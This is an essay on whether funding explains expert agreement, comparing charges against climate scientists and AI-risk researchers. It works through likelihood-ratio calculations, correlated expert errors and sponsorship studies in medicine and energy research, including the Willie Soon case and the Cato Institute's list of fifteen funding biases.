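# Does funding explain expert agreement? The charge against climate scientists and against those who warn about AI

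## What the funding charge says and how to test it

People who cannot judge the evidence in a scientific field themselves usually rely on its experts, especially when the experts agree. The funding charge is the objection that experts agree because of who pays them, so their agreement is weak evidence for what they agree on. Critics have long made this charge against climate scientists. More recently, critics, many of them different people, have made it against researchers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence.

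Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the climate, and governments pay for most of the research behind that finding. The agreement among AI experts is looser and concerns a probability. Many think AI carries a non-negligible chance of catastrophe, which for some includes AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. An expert who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 40% both count as worried. Much of the money for studying such risks comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with money and careers. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI companies employ many of the other researchers.

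### The two charges at their strongest

A critic of climate science can make the funding charge without accusing anyone of fraud. On this account, governments award the research grants, and they gain from a threat that only they can meet because it justifies new taxes, agencies and powers. A researcher who reported that the problem was small would weaken the case for funding the field. The scientists who rank grant applications have careers that depend on the problem being large. Young people who doubt it choose another subject or fail to get a post. After decades of this, the critic says, nearly everyone left in the field will agree, whatever the truth about carbon dioxide.

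The parallel case about AI is that research on AI risk was a tiny field until a few wealthy donors who already feared AI paid for institutes, fellowships and courses, which drew mostly people who shared that fear. AI companies have their own motive for warning about AI. Saying that a product could end civilization can make it seem worth investing in, and safety rules that a large company can afford may put its smaller rivals out of business. A company that shapes regulation to serve itself in this way has achieved regulatory capture.

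In both cases, the critic claims that the experts would have agreed on their view even if it were false. Showing that they were funded does not prove this, because nearly all research is funded, including research that turns out to be right.

### What money can change

A government that offers grants for work on coastal flooding will get more papers about coastal flooding, and applicants will mention floods in proposals that are mainly about something else. This topic effect changes which questions researchers study and the words they use, so it inflates any count of papers on a subject. It does not by itself change researchers' answers about whether humans are causing global warming, so it does little to weaken their agreement as evidence. But if nobody in a field has the money to explore a rival explanation, researchers may agree only because the alternative was never investigated.

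Most people take the charge to mean a conclusion effect, in which funding changes what researchers report on a given question, whether through fraud, a convenient choice of method or wishful reading of an ambiguous result. Comparisons of company-sponsored and independent drug studies suggest that this effect is real. Where it occurs, it directly weakens agreement as evidence, because the researchers would have reported the same thing even if the facts had been different.

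Money can also bias a field whose members are all honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so suppressing the irregularity seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse, and the Harvard group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less. The manufacturers gave their contracts to the researchers who counted beats. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled the contracts. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory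 panels, and counting beats became the normal method even among cardiologists who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. They are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had used the same method before the money came. The companies produced a selection effect, in which funding changes who enters and stays in a field without changing anyone's mind. The money might still have influenced these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whom money cannot sway and who revise their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. The simulated researchers compare two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so the worse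 treatment looks better by some researchers' measures. A simulated company then funds only the researchers whose methods favor its product. Those researchers run more trials, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of whoever is most productive.

The simulated community settled on the better treatment less often once the company began paying, and the more it paid, the worse the community did. The effect vanished if all the researchers started with the same method, because the company could not select among them. Adding a public agency that gave grants to the most productive researchers made matters worse, because company funding had already made its recipients more productive. The outcome improved if the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity. Defending climate scientists or AI researchers as honest therefore answers only part of either charge, because funding can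 also bias a field by affecting which sincere researchers are in it.

The heart-drug manufacturers also used their money to create a publicity effect, in which funding changes whose conclusions the public and officials hear. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Doubters attended, but the organizers did not give them speaking slots. A publicity effect misleads an audience about how much experts agree. Surveying the whole field, preferably in private, can correct this, but it doesn't address selection, because it misses people who left the field or never entered it.

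### A bad origin does not make a claim false

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A claim can be true even if a company paid for the research or a crank proposed it. A more careful objection, called a debunking argument, is that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

Whether a cause discredits a belief depends on how it led to the belief. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of White believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because of a memory that the baby's name is Owen. This cause doesn't discredit the belief, since parents usually give that name to boys, which makes the memory a good reason for the belief. Money can work in the same way. Governments paid for the satellites and ocean buoys whose readings helped to persuade scientists that the planet is warming. Government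 money is therefore among the causes of the belief, but it led to the belief through measurements of the sea's actual temperature. A critic who wants to debunk the belief has to identify some way the money would have produced it even if the sea had not warmed.

A critic who finds such a route has removed one piece of evidence for the claim, the experts' agreement. The claim still has whatever support it gets from measurements, physical theory, experiments and arguments a reader can follow. Neither charge can show that the planet is not warming or that AI is safe. To treat agreement as evidence against the claim, the critic would need to show that experts agree more readily when the claim is false. That can happen in principle, for instance if a company pays for reassuring studies only when it knows its product is dangerous, but critics who make either charge don't usually allege this.

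Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that expert agreement deserves trust when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. The competing explanations are luck, a bias or misleading evidence that the experts cannot escape, and motives unrelated to evidence. Miller illustrates the last of these with a 1956 report by leading American geneticists on the dangers of radiation. The geneticists disagreed considerably about safe doses but presented a united front, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

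To rule out such explanations, Miller sets three conditions, which a field can meet to varying degrees. The experts must share standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing on the same thing. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. And the group must be socially diverse, including in its financial ties. A thought experiment supports the demand for diversity. Suppose that population studies, chemical analyses and other research all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and nobody can find a fault in them. Then we learn that tobacco companies supported every study. The evidence is the same, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. People who make the climate and AI charges ask the public to see the experts this way. Whether the comparison fits depends on whether a single interest supports all the work.

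### How much agreement is worth

The argument can be expressed in numbers with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this tool to show that a headcount can be worthless. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the guru assert something may be evidence for it, but hearing a follower repeat it adds no further evidence, because the follower would have repeated it whether it was true or false. The follower therefore contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the likelihood ratio. The same is true of someone who echoes the guru only 40% of the time, if they do so just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A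 second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the view separately, such as through an independent experiment, or may listen to the first expert's reasons and test them against objections.

Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument does not hold in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. There is room for exceptions, since a follower who chose this guru over others with some care provides a small piece of evidence by choosing. But the funding charge needs only the core of the argument, with a funder in place of the guru.

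If ten experts are independent of each other and each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the chance that all ten say a true claim is true is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. The chance that all ten say a false claim is true is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. The likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)^10, about 4,800. Someone who thought the claim as likely as not before learning that all ten experts agreed it was true should now be almost certain of it.

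Now suppose there is a 5% chance that funding would have produced unanimous agreement whatever the truth. If the claim is true, the probability of unanimity is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, about 0.077. If it is false, it is 0.05 plus a negligible amount. The ratio falls from 4,800 to about 1.5, and the person who began at even odds should end at only about 61%. Smaller suspicions do damage too:

| Chance that funding would have produced agreement regardless of the truth | Likelihood ratio when all ten agree |
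|---|---|
| None | about 4,800 |
| 0.1% | about 29 |
| 1% | about 3.8 |
| 5% | about 1.5 |
| 20% | about 1.1 |

The fall is so steep because experts who are right only 70% of the time rarely all agree unless their agreement was bought, and the 5% chance that it was bought is higher than the chance of honest unanimity. A person who starts with even odds on the claim and a 5% suspicion of the funder should raise that suspicion to about 79% on seeing all ten agree. So the critics are right that a modest doubt about funding can remove most of the value of a headcount.

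This result depends heavily on a single cause moving all ten experts together. If each expert instead had a 5% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others, the ratio would still be about 2,000. Independent corruption barely weakens the evidence from a large group. To weaken it substantially, a critic must point to a common influence that reaches nearly everyone, such as one funder or several funders who want the same thing.

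Agreement from a few independent experts strengthens the evidence considerably. Suppose three more experts, also right 70% of the time, take no money from the suspect funder and formed their views separately. If they agree with the first ten, they multiply the ratio by (0.7/0.3)^3, or about 12.7. This raises it from 1.5, the ratio from the ten funded experts alone, to nearly 20, and someone who began at even odds should now be about 95% confident.

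An opposed-interest source, meaning someone whose funder would prefer the opposite conclusion, is at least as good. If funding had determined the person's answer, it would have been no. A yes therefore shows that funding did not determine it, so the opinion keeps its full weight of 0.7/0.3 however suspicious one is of the funder.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for climate science or AI. Real experts share textbooks, data and journals even when they share no funder. They also differ in skill, and for many questions 70% is too low. With experts who are right 90% of the time, a 5% suspicion leaves a ratio of about 7.6. At that level of suspicion the ratio can never exceed 20, however good or numerous the experts are, because a false claim would still win their agreement one time in twenty. The example also treats bought agreement as all or nothing, when real funding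 shifts some people a little. Under that assumption, a seven-to-three split among ten experts who are each right 70% of the time oddly gives a ratio of about 30, far better than unanimity, because a funder with total control would have silenced the three dissenters. Real funders seldom have total control, but dissenters who keep their jobs are still some evidence that funders do not dictate the answer.

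Nobody has measured the 5% figure for either field, and much of the argument about funding is about how large that number is.

### Agreement on a number

The example concerned a yes-or-no verdict, which suits the agreement that humans are warming the climate. Experts on AI risk more often give probabilities, and a reader who wants to use them will probably take an average, which calls for a different calculation.

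Averaging experts' estimates tends to cancel their independent errors but not the errors they share. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical errors. If the experts are equally accurate individually, the average of n of them is as precise as the average of n/(1+(n−1)r) independent experts. A hundred experts count as about 9 independent ones when r is 0.1 and about 2 when r is 0.5. Adding more people soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand experts count as fewer than two when r is 0.5.

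Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators with such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random errors still cancel, so the panel's average is steadier and looks more trustworthy than one member's judgment, but it is almost as biased. If every expert also leans the same way by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that part of the error, regardless of how many experts there are or how strongly their biases correlate.

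Measuring r requires knowing the right answers, so good recent measurements come from AI models that grade other models' work on questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain and colleagues also tested highly accurate models from different companies and found their errors about as correlated as those of models from a single company. Human experts with different employers may also make correlated errors if they learned from the same teachers.

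The formula describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also concerns shared errors rather than agreement, and ten people who read the same accurate thermometer will agree closely without sharing any mistake. No one can compute r for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because the event would happen once or never, so there is no record of past errors to correlate. Readers can therefore use the formula to see how quickly shared errors could reduce the effective number of independent experts on AI risk, but not to find out whether they have.

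A high correlation need not come from money either. As *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes, people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and the group can become less accurate. But Miller objects to Goldman's account on the ground that scientists who divide up the work and criticize each other's reasoning depend on each other heavily, and often reach better conclusions than they would have reached alone. That seems right, so the critics need to show a particular kind of dependence, one that would have held the experts to their view even if the evidence had gone the other way.

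### Five tests

Information about an expert's interests is, as Goldman observes, among the easier things for an outsider to obtain. Anyone can find out who paid for a study without understanding the study. This probably accounts for some of the appeal of the funding charge, and it is also a reason to ask more of the charge than a list of grants. Five questions help to estimate how likely it is that money would have produced the agreement regardless of the truth:

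1. Did the belief come before the money?
2. Do people with different or opposed paymasters agree?
3. Does opinion move when the funder's wishes change?
4. Does the funder gain from this conclusion?
5. Can outsiders check the evidence?

If researchers held a view before anyone paid them to hold it, the payment did not cause the view, though it may still discourage them from changing their minds. This test rules out the conclusion effect as the origin of their belief, but it does not rule out the selection effect, so Morganroth would have passed it easily. For a whole field, one has to ask how common the view was, before the money arrived, among people who had looked into the question, and whether its share then grew because of new evidence or because of new salaries.

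Agreement across funders is the most powerful of the five tests, for the same reason that three outsiders outweighed ten insiders in the example. Counting funders is not enough, because different interests can favor the same error. Miller gives the case of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential paper by a prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies were selling patients a continuous supply of patented antacids and had little reason to look for an infection that one course of antibiotics would cure. These influences were largely separate, but all favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by swallowing the bacteria and then taking antibiotics as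 a cure. Defenders of an expert agreement therefore gain only a little by showing that the experts have many funders, and much more by showing that some of those funders would have liked a different answer.

The charge can be tested when funders change their minds or voters replace them. If money sustains the agreement, the agreement should weaken or reverse once funders favor a different conclusion. In the example of the ten experts and the 5% suspicion, if the funder switches sides and the experts keep their view, the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 6.4, assuming that bought experts would keep their view only one time in ten and honest ones always would. Timing complicates the test, because researchers who shade their conclusions to please a funder can adjust within a grant cycle, but a selection effect works through hiring and retirement and may take a generation to show. It also matters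 whether the opinion or the funding changed first. Winkle's opinion changed before the funding ended, which is evidence about how the companies chose people but not evidence that they had changed Winkle's mind.

A critic has to show that the funder gains, on balance, from the specific claim the experts agree on. Critics tend to skip this step or to show a gain from a different claim. They can easily show that a funder or a research community benefits when people think a subject is important. Goldman takes seriously the possibility that a whole discipline might habitually overstate its evidence to improve its funding prospects, and that outsiders would have trouble noticing. But a subject can be important while its central question stays open. A climate scientist who wanted only to keep the grants coming could say that the cause of the warming was uncertain and that more research was needed.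 A donor who sincerely wants to prevent an AI catastrophe would be glad to learn that the danger is small, although the staff of the institutes the donor supports might be less glad. For a company that sells AI, talk of extinction may attract both investors and regulators.

The last test is whether outsiders can check the evidence. If they can obtain the data, repeat the analysis and publish what they find, a funder who wanted a false agreement would have to control them too. Even people without training can sometimes check a claim, given time. Goldman points out that only an expert can say today whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. Facts about funding can't easily undermine trust in an expert whose predictions keep coming true. Climate scientists have had decades to make predictions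 and see whether they came true. Those who warn of an AI catastrophe can point to experiments that others can repeat and to forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year. But people could confirm their central claim only if the catastrophe happened, and they might not survive it.

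## Company-sponsored research in medicine and energy

The effect of funding on research is easiest to measure in medicine. Companies pay for many studies of their own drugs, and governments and charities pay for others. Most published reports name the funder, so anyone can compare the results of company-funded studies with those of the rest.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The latest version, from 2017, covers 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers include more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence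 interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies report favorable results and half draw favorable conclusions, those ratios imply that about 64% and 67% of sponsored studies will do so, respectively. Only four papers had usable data on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Cochrane found that sponsored studies randomized patients and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and more often kept people from knowing who was receiving which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often.

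Sponsored trials could succeed more often even without bias. A company usually pays for a large trial only after earlier research has made its drug look promising, while a public agency may test treatments that nobody expects to work. Comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same product is a way to check this explanation.

Doctors gave cancer patients drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, and laboratory researchers investigated whether these drugs might also help tumors grow. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) reports that in 32 of 34 studies, independent researchers found that the drugs triggered signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported such signals. A company's skill at picking promising products can't explain this difference, because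 both groups studied the same kind of drug.

### Statins and infant formula

*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues, 2013) collected 75 studies of whether the benefits of statins, which lower cholesterol, justify their cost. It counted 14 of the studies twice because they covered both healthy people and people who already had cardiovascular disease, making 89 evaluations. None of the 54 company-sponsored evaluations reached an unfavorable or neutral conclusion, while 13 of the 35 others did.

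Nearly all of the difference came from evaluations of statins for people without cardiovascular disease. These people have less to gain from the drug, so whether it is worth the money depends more on what the researcher assumes about risks, prices and how long the benefit lasts. Funding therefore seems to have mattered most where the evidence left the most to researchers' judgment. For patients who already had the disease, most independent researchers also thought statins were worth the money, so sponsored studies could be only a little more favorable.

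The study has weaknesses. Its "other" group includes 13 papers that disclosed no funding, some of which may have had a sponsor. Researchers often reuse one economic model for several countries, so the 89 evaluations are not fully independent. And someone had to judge whether each conclusion was favorable. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a split as wide as 0 of 54 against 13 of 35.

Other comparisons find no clear effect. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or ingredients that feed helpful bacteria. Food companies supported 40 of the trials, other funders paid for 11, and 16 had no named funder. The review found no statistically significant link between a trial's funder and its overall conclusion.

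| Question | Favorable conclusions, company-funded | Favorable conclusions, other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Are statins worth their cost for people without cardiovascular disease? | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Are statins worth their cost for people who already have it? | 30 of 30 (100%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Do the additions improve infant formula? | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

The formula result is weaker evidence against a sponsorship effect than it appears. Company-funded trials reached favorable conclusions about 1.26 times as often as independently funded ones, which is close to the ratio in the Cochrane review. But with only 11 independent trials, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Mugambi and colleagues also counted a trial as company-funded if a company had only donated the formula, which may have diluted any effect.

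The trials show that researchers can be too enthusiastic even without a sponsor. Most measured outcomes showed no significant benefit from the additions, yet 73% of all the trials, including most of the independent ones, had favorable conclusions. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of surgical fields, of which five found a sponsorship effect and six did not. The average effect across medicine is therefore a poor guide to any particular field.

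### How sponsors get favorable results without fraud

A company can do a lot to determine a trial's outcome before any patient enrolls. It can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or with a rival drug at too low a dose. It can recruit the patients most likely to respond, or end the trial before slow side effects appear. It can also measure something easier to change than survival, as the makers of the heart-rhythm drugs did. Sismondo notes that Merck used most of these techniques in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. The staff may run such a trial properly, so a reviewer who checks only how well they ran it will miss that the company chose a convenient question.

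Companies also influence which finished trials reach the journals. If a company runs twenty trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, it can expect about one apparent success. Doctors who see only that trial will think the drug works. Something like this happened with antidepressants. Companies had to submit their trials to regulators, so researchers could compare all the trials with the published ones. The successful trials were much more likely to appear in journals, sometimes more than once. Fugh-Berman also cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Of the trials paid for entirely by industry, 32% were published within two years of completion, compared with 54% of government-funded trials. Some of that gap may be due to ordinary delay or lack of interest.

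Sponsors can also choose the researcher. A former drug company executive told Fugh-Berman that it benefits companies to "selectively support particular researchers whose point of view supports marketing goals." Holman and Bruner simulated this selection effect.

The company often does much of the research itself. About 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to firms that run trials for hire, according to Sismondo. Company statisticians commonly analyze the results, and ghostwriters draft articles that academics then sign. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials and found that industry analysts had worked on the data in 280 of them. A funder who only awards a grant has far fewer ways to influence the resulting paper.

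### Fossil-fuel money at university energy centers

Energy policy has no close equivalent to repeated drug trials. University energy centers publish reports on fuels, markets and regulation, mostly without peer review, and politicians cite them. Oil and gas companies help fund some of these centers. Exxon alone has put more than $700 million into research partnerships with US universities since 2010, according to investigations cited in *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026).

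*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) tested whether centers with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favorably about natural gas, which all the major fossil-fuel companies produce. The researchers collected reports from 26 centers in the United States, Britain and Canada and used public lists of donors to judge which centers depended on fossil-fuel money. Centers at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received especially large donations. The researchers then scored 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, using VADER, software that rates each sentence between −1 and +1 based on a dictionary of positive and negative words.

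The fossil-funded centers wrote more positively about gas than about renewable sources, and as positively about gas as the industry's trade groups did. Centers that depended less on fossil-fuel money wrote more positively about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. Fossil-funded centers also used more positive language when they named the companies that funded them.

Bordoff and Heal, both Columbia researchers, dispute these findings in *Comments on Almond et al*. Jason Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, so he has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the examples. They object that VADER scores the general mood of a sentence, not its attitude to gas. For example, it gave a high positive score to a sentence about people being happy to have got rid of natural gas. About a third of the 1,556 Columbia "sentences" on gas were scraps of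 tables, page headers and footnotes. The highest-scoring passage was jumbled text from a two-column page, which mixed a remark on gas prices with phrases about peace in the Middle East. VADER rated 68% of the passages positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about each passage's attitude to gas, it rated 24% positive and 65% neutral.

These examples are good reason to distrust the individual scores. They are weaker evidence against the comparison between centers, because a tool that misreads everyone's sentences in the same way will not make one group look friendlier to gas than another. To explain the gap, the errors would have to favor the fossil-funded centers. They could have, since a report on diplomacy contains many words like "peace" and "security" that have nothing to do with the merits of gas. But Bordoff and Heal ran only Columbia's passages through ChatGPT, so their test cannot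 show whether a better tool would still find a gap between centers.

Their objection to the choice of centers is stronger. Columbia's center writes about markets and geopolitics, including Russia's gas exports to Europe, while many of the centers with less fossil-fuel money focus on climate and sustainability. Almond and colleagues left out Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers subjects closer to Columbia's. The difference in tone may therefore come from the difference in topics. Companies might still have caused it by funding centers that study gas markets, but that would not show that anyone changed a conclusion to please them.

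The results for oil also fit poorly with the funding explanation. Most of the companies funding these centers earn far more from oil than from gas, yet the centers with less fossil-fuel money wrote more favorably about oil. The finding about named funders is harder to attribute to subject matter. But the Columbia data included a page of acknowledgments that VADER scored as very positive, and sentences thanking a company for its support would probably score well too. In a longer *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal point out that Almond and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence.

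A committee at Columbia University (2026) declined to take sides on the study's method but said the study illustrated the risk of actual and perceived bias that comes with large donations. Fossil-fuel companies provided about 15% of the energy center's funding in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly as general-purpose gifts, which receive less scrutiny than grants for specific projects. The committee advised against banning the money and recommended that the center disclose it prominently on its website. It also noted that fossil-fuel companies had once paid Columbia researchers to sample carbon dioxide in the oceans and do basic climate modeling. The industry has therefore paid for measurements that do not suit it, in addition to policy reports that may serve its interests.

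### Willie Soon's undisclosed funding

Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributed much of recent global warming to the sun, is the best-known case of a climate skeptic funded by companies. In February 2015, Justin Gillis and John Schwartz of *The New York Times* reported on documents, obtained by Greenpeace through a freedom of information request, showing that Soon had accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over about a decade. He had not disclosed this funding in at least eleven papers since 2008, and at least eight of those omissions appeared to break the journals' rules. In correspondence with funders, he had called papers and testimony to Congress "deliverables."

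In a statement released by the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, Soon replied that money had never motivated the research. Soon also claimed to have followed the field's usual disclosure practices and offered to disclose more if journals required the same of everyone.

That defense may be sincere, and the documents cannot disprove it, because nobody knows what Soon would have concluded without the money. But companies may have paid Soon for views he already held. If so, the money changed how much skeptical research appeared and how widely people heard about it, even if Soon was sincere. The failure to disclose the funding did separate harm, because readers needed to know about it to weigh the papers.

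The funding still does not show that Soon was wrong about the sun. Satellite measurements are much better evidence, because they show no upward trend in the sun's output since the late 1970s, while the planet has warmed considerably.

### When a discount is justified

The case for discounting company-sponsored drug research is strong because independent researchers have studied the same questions and reached less favorable answers. Siena and colleagues examined 409 trials with industry funding and found that 364, or 89%, favored the sponsor's treatment. Without similar independent trials, nobody can say how much of that 89% is bias, because companies choose promising drugs to test and successful trials attract more citations.

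The sponsor's interest is also obvious. A company that sells a statin gains if researchers call the drug good value, so critics can predict the direction of the bias before looking at the results.

The size of the difference then shows how much to discount sponsored studies. Suppose that half of the drugs in trials work and that an independent study gets the answer right 70% of the time. Half of the independent studies will be favorable, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If sponsorship raises the share of favorable studies by Cochrane's factor of 1.27, about 27% of sponsored studies would have to come out favorable whether or not the drug works. A favorable sponsored study would then have a ratio of about 1.6, and nearly two of them would be needed to match the evidence from one favorable independent study, assuming that the bias affects each study separately. An unfavorable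 sponsored study would keep its full weight, like any opinion that goes against its source's interest.

So even in medicine, the average measured bias justifies giving sponsored research less weight, not ignoring it. The discount should be larger where the gap is larger. If sponsored evaluations of statins for healthy people would have been favorable whether or not the drugs were worth their cost, a favorable one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence that they are.

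The evidence from energy research gives weaker grounds for discounting company-funded findings than the evidence from drug studies does. The energy companies' interest is clear, but the centers that Almond and colleagues compared often worked on different questions, and Soon is a single researcher with no comparison group. To justify discounting the findings of climate scientists or AI researchers as firmly as those of company-funded drug studies, a critic would need to find people with different funding who had studied the same question and reached a different answer.

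## The claim that climate scientists follow government grants

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT, made the best-known statement of the funding charge against climate science in *Climate of Fear*, an article published in *The Wall Street Journal* in April 2006. He described a cycle in which scientists make ambiguous statements about the climate, people with an interest in alarm exaggerate them, and politicians feel pressure to act and pay for more research, which produces more statements to exaggerate. Federal spending on climate research had grown from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion, which Lindzen took as a measure of the alarmists' success. He also named scientists who he said had lost grants or jobs after expressing doubts.

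Lindzen accepted that the planet had warmed by about a degree since the late 19th century, that carbon dioxide had increased by about 30%, and that the gas should contribute to future warming. The dispute was over whether humans had caused the warming so far and whether it was dangerous. RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists, replied the same day that there was no evidence that alarm improved anyone's chances of getting a grant.

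In *Climate Money* (2009), the Australian science writer Joanne Nova counted $79 billion of US government spending related to climate change since 1989, more than 3,000 times the $23 million that ExxonMobil had reportedly given to skeptics. The $79 billion included technology, foreign aid and tax breaks, and only about $32 billion of it was for research. But Nova's main argument does not depend on the exact total. She argues that if the government funds nearly all the research, many people earn a living by finding evidence for human-caused warming and almost nobody earns one by looking for mistakes in it. The evidence then accumulates in one direction even if every researcher is honest.

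Lindzen returned to the subject in 2015. A Democratic congressman had responded to revelations about Willie Soon's funding by investigating seven researchers, including Lindzen, and asking MIT for Lindzen's funding records (Bastasch, 2015, *Top MIT Scientist*). Lindzen answered in *The Political Assault on Climate Skeptics* that billions of dollars had gone into studies that supported alarm.

The spending figures are weak evidence for the charge, because research budgets would grow whether governments were paying for alarming findings or scientists had found a real threat. Lindzen asked in his 2006 article who pays for research on AIDS, space or climate when there is nothing alarming about them. Governments did spend more on AIDS research once the disease caused alarm, but the alarm was justified because the disease was killing people.

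### The Cato Institute's fifteen biases

The most systematic version of the charge came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that the oil billionaire Charles Koch co-founded. In *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, Wojick and Michaels (2015) define funding-induced bias as scientific activity in which "the prospect of funding influences the result in a way that benefits the funder." They stress that the bias need not be dishonest, since scientists normally defend the basic beliefs of their field. An agency that has built its policies on those beliefs might pay for research that takes a policy for granted instead of evaluating it, or keep funding an old theory after scientists have begun to question it.

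Wojick and Michaels list fifteen practices through which this could happen. Fourteen of them can be sorted by what the money would change:

| What the money would change | Practices, numbered as in the Cato paper |
|---|---|
| Which questions researchers study (topic effect) | 1. Agency programs with a biased focus; 2. Agency plans and calls for proposals with an agenda |
| Who gets funded (selection effect) | 3. Biased peer review of proposals; 4. Biased choices among proposals by agency staff |
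| What researchers report (conclusion effect) | 5. Models with biased assumptions; 7. Biased summaries of the literature; 8. Failure to report negative results; 9. Manipulation of data; 11. Conjectures stated as facts; 12. False confidence in tentative findings |
| What other people see and hear (publicity effect) | 6. Biased peer review of journal articles; 10. Refusal to share data with critics; 13. Exaggeration of a finding's importance; 14. Further exaggeration by the press |

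The fifteenth practice is more funding with the same agenda, which starts the cycle again.

In one version of the claim, these biases combine in a "cascading amplification." Congress gives an agency a biased budget, and the agency issues several biased calls for proposals. Each call leads to several biased projects, each project to several articles and press releases, and each press release to several news stories that compete to exaggerate it. One budget decision could produce hundreds or thousands of overblown stories this way. The mechanism is plausible, but its last stages increase the amount of news coverage, not the number of scientists who agree. It could explain why the public hears so much about climate change without explaining why researchers give the same answer in surveys.

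Wojick and Michaels write that they "make no specific allegations of Federal funding induced bias" and that finding out whether a cascade has occurred would take systematic research. To see whether anyone had done such research, they searched Google Scholar for titles from 2010 to 2014 and found 236 containing "publication bias" but none containing all three of the words "Federal," "research" and "bias." A title search is crude, but they were probably right that researchers had studied the effects of company money much more than those of government money.

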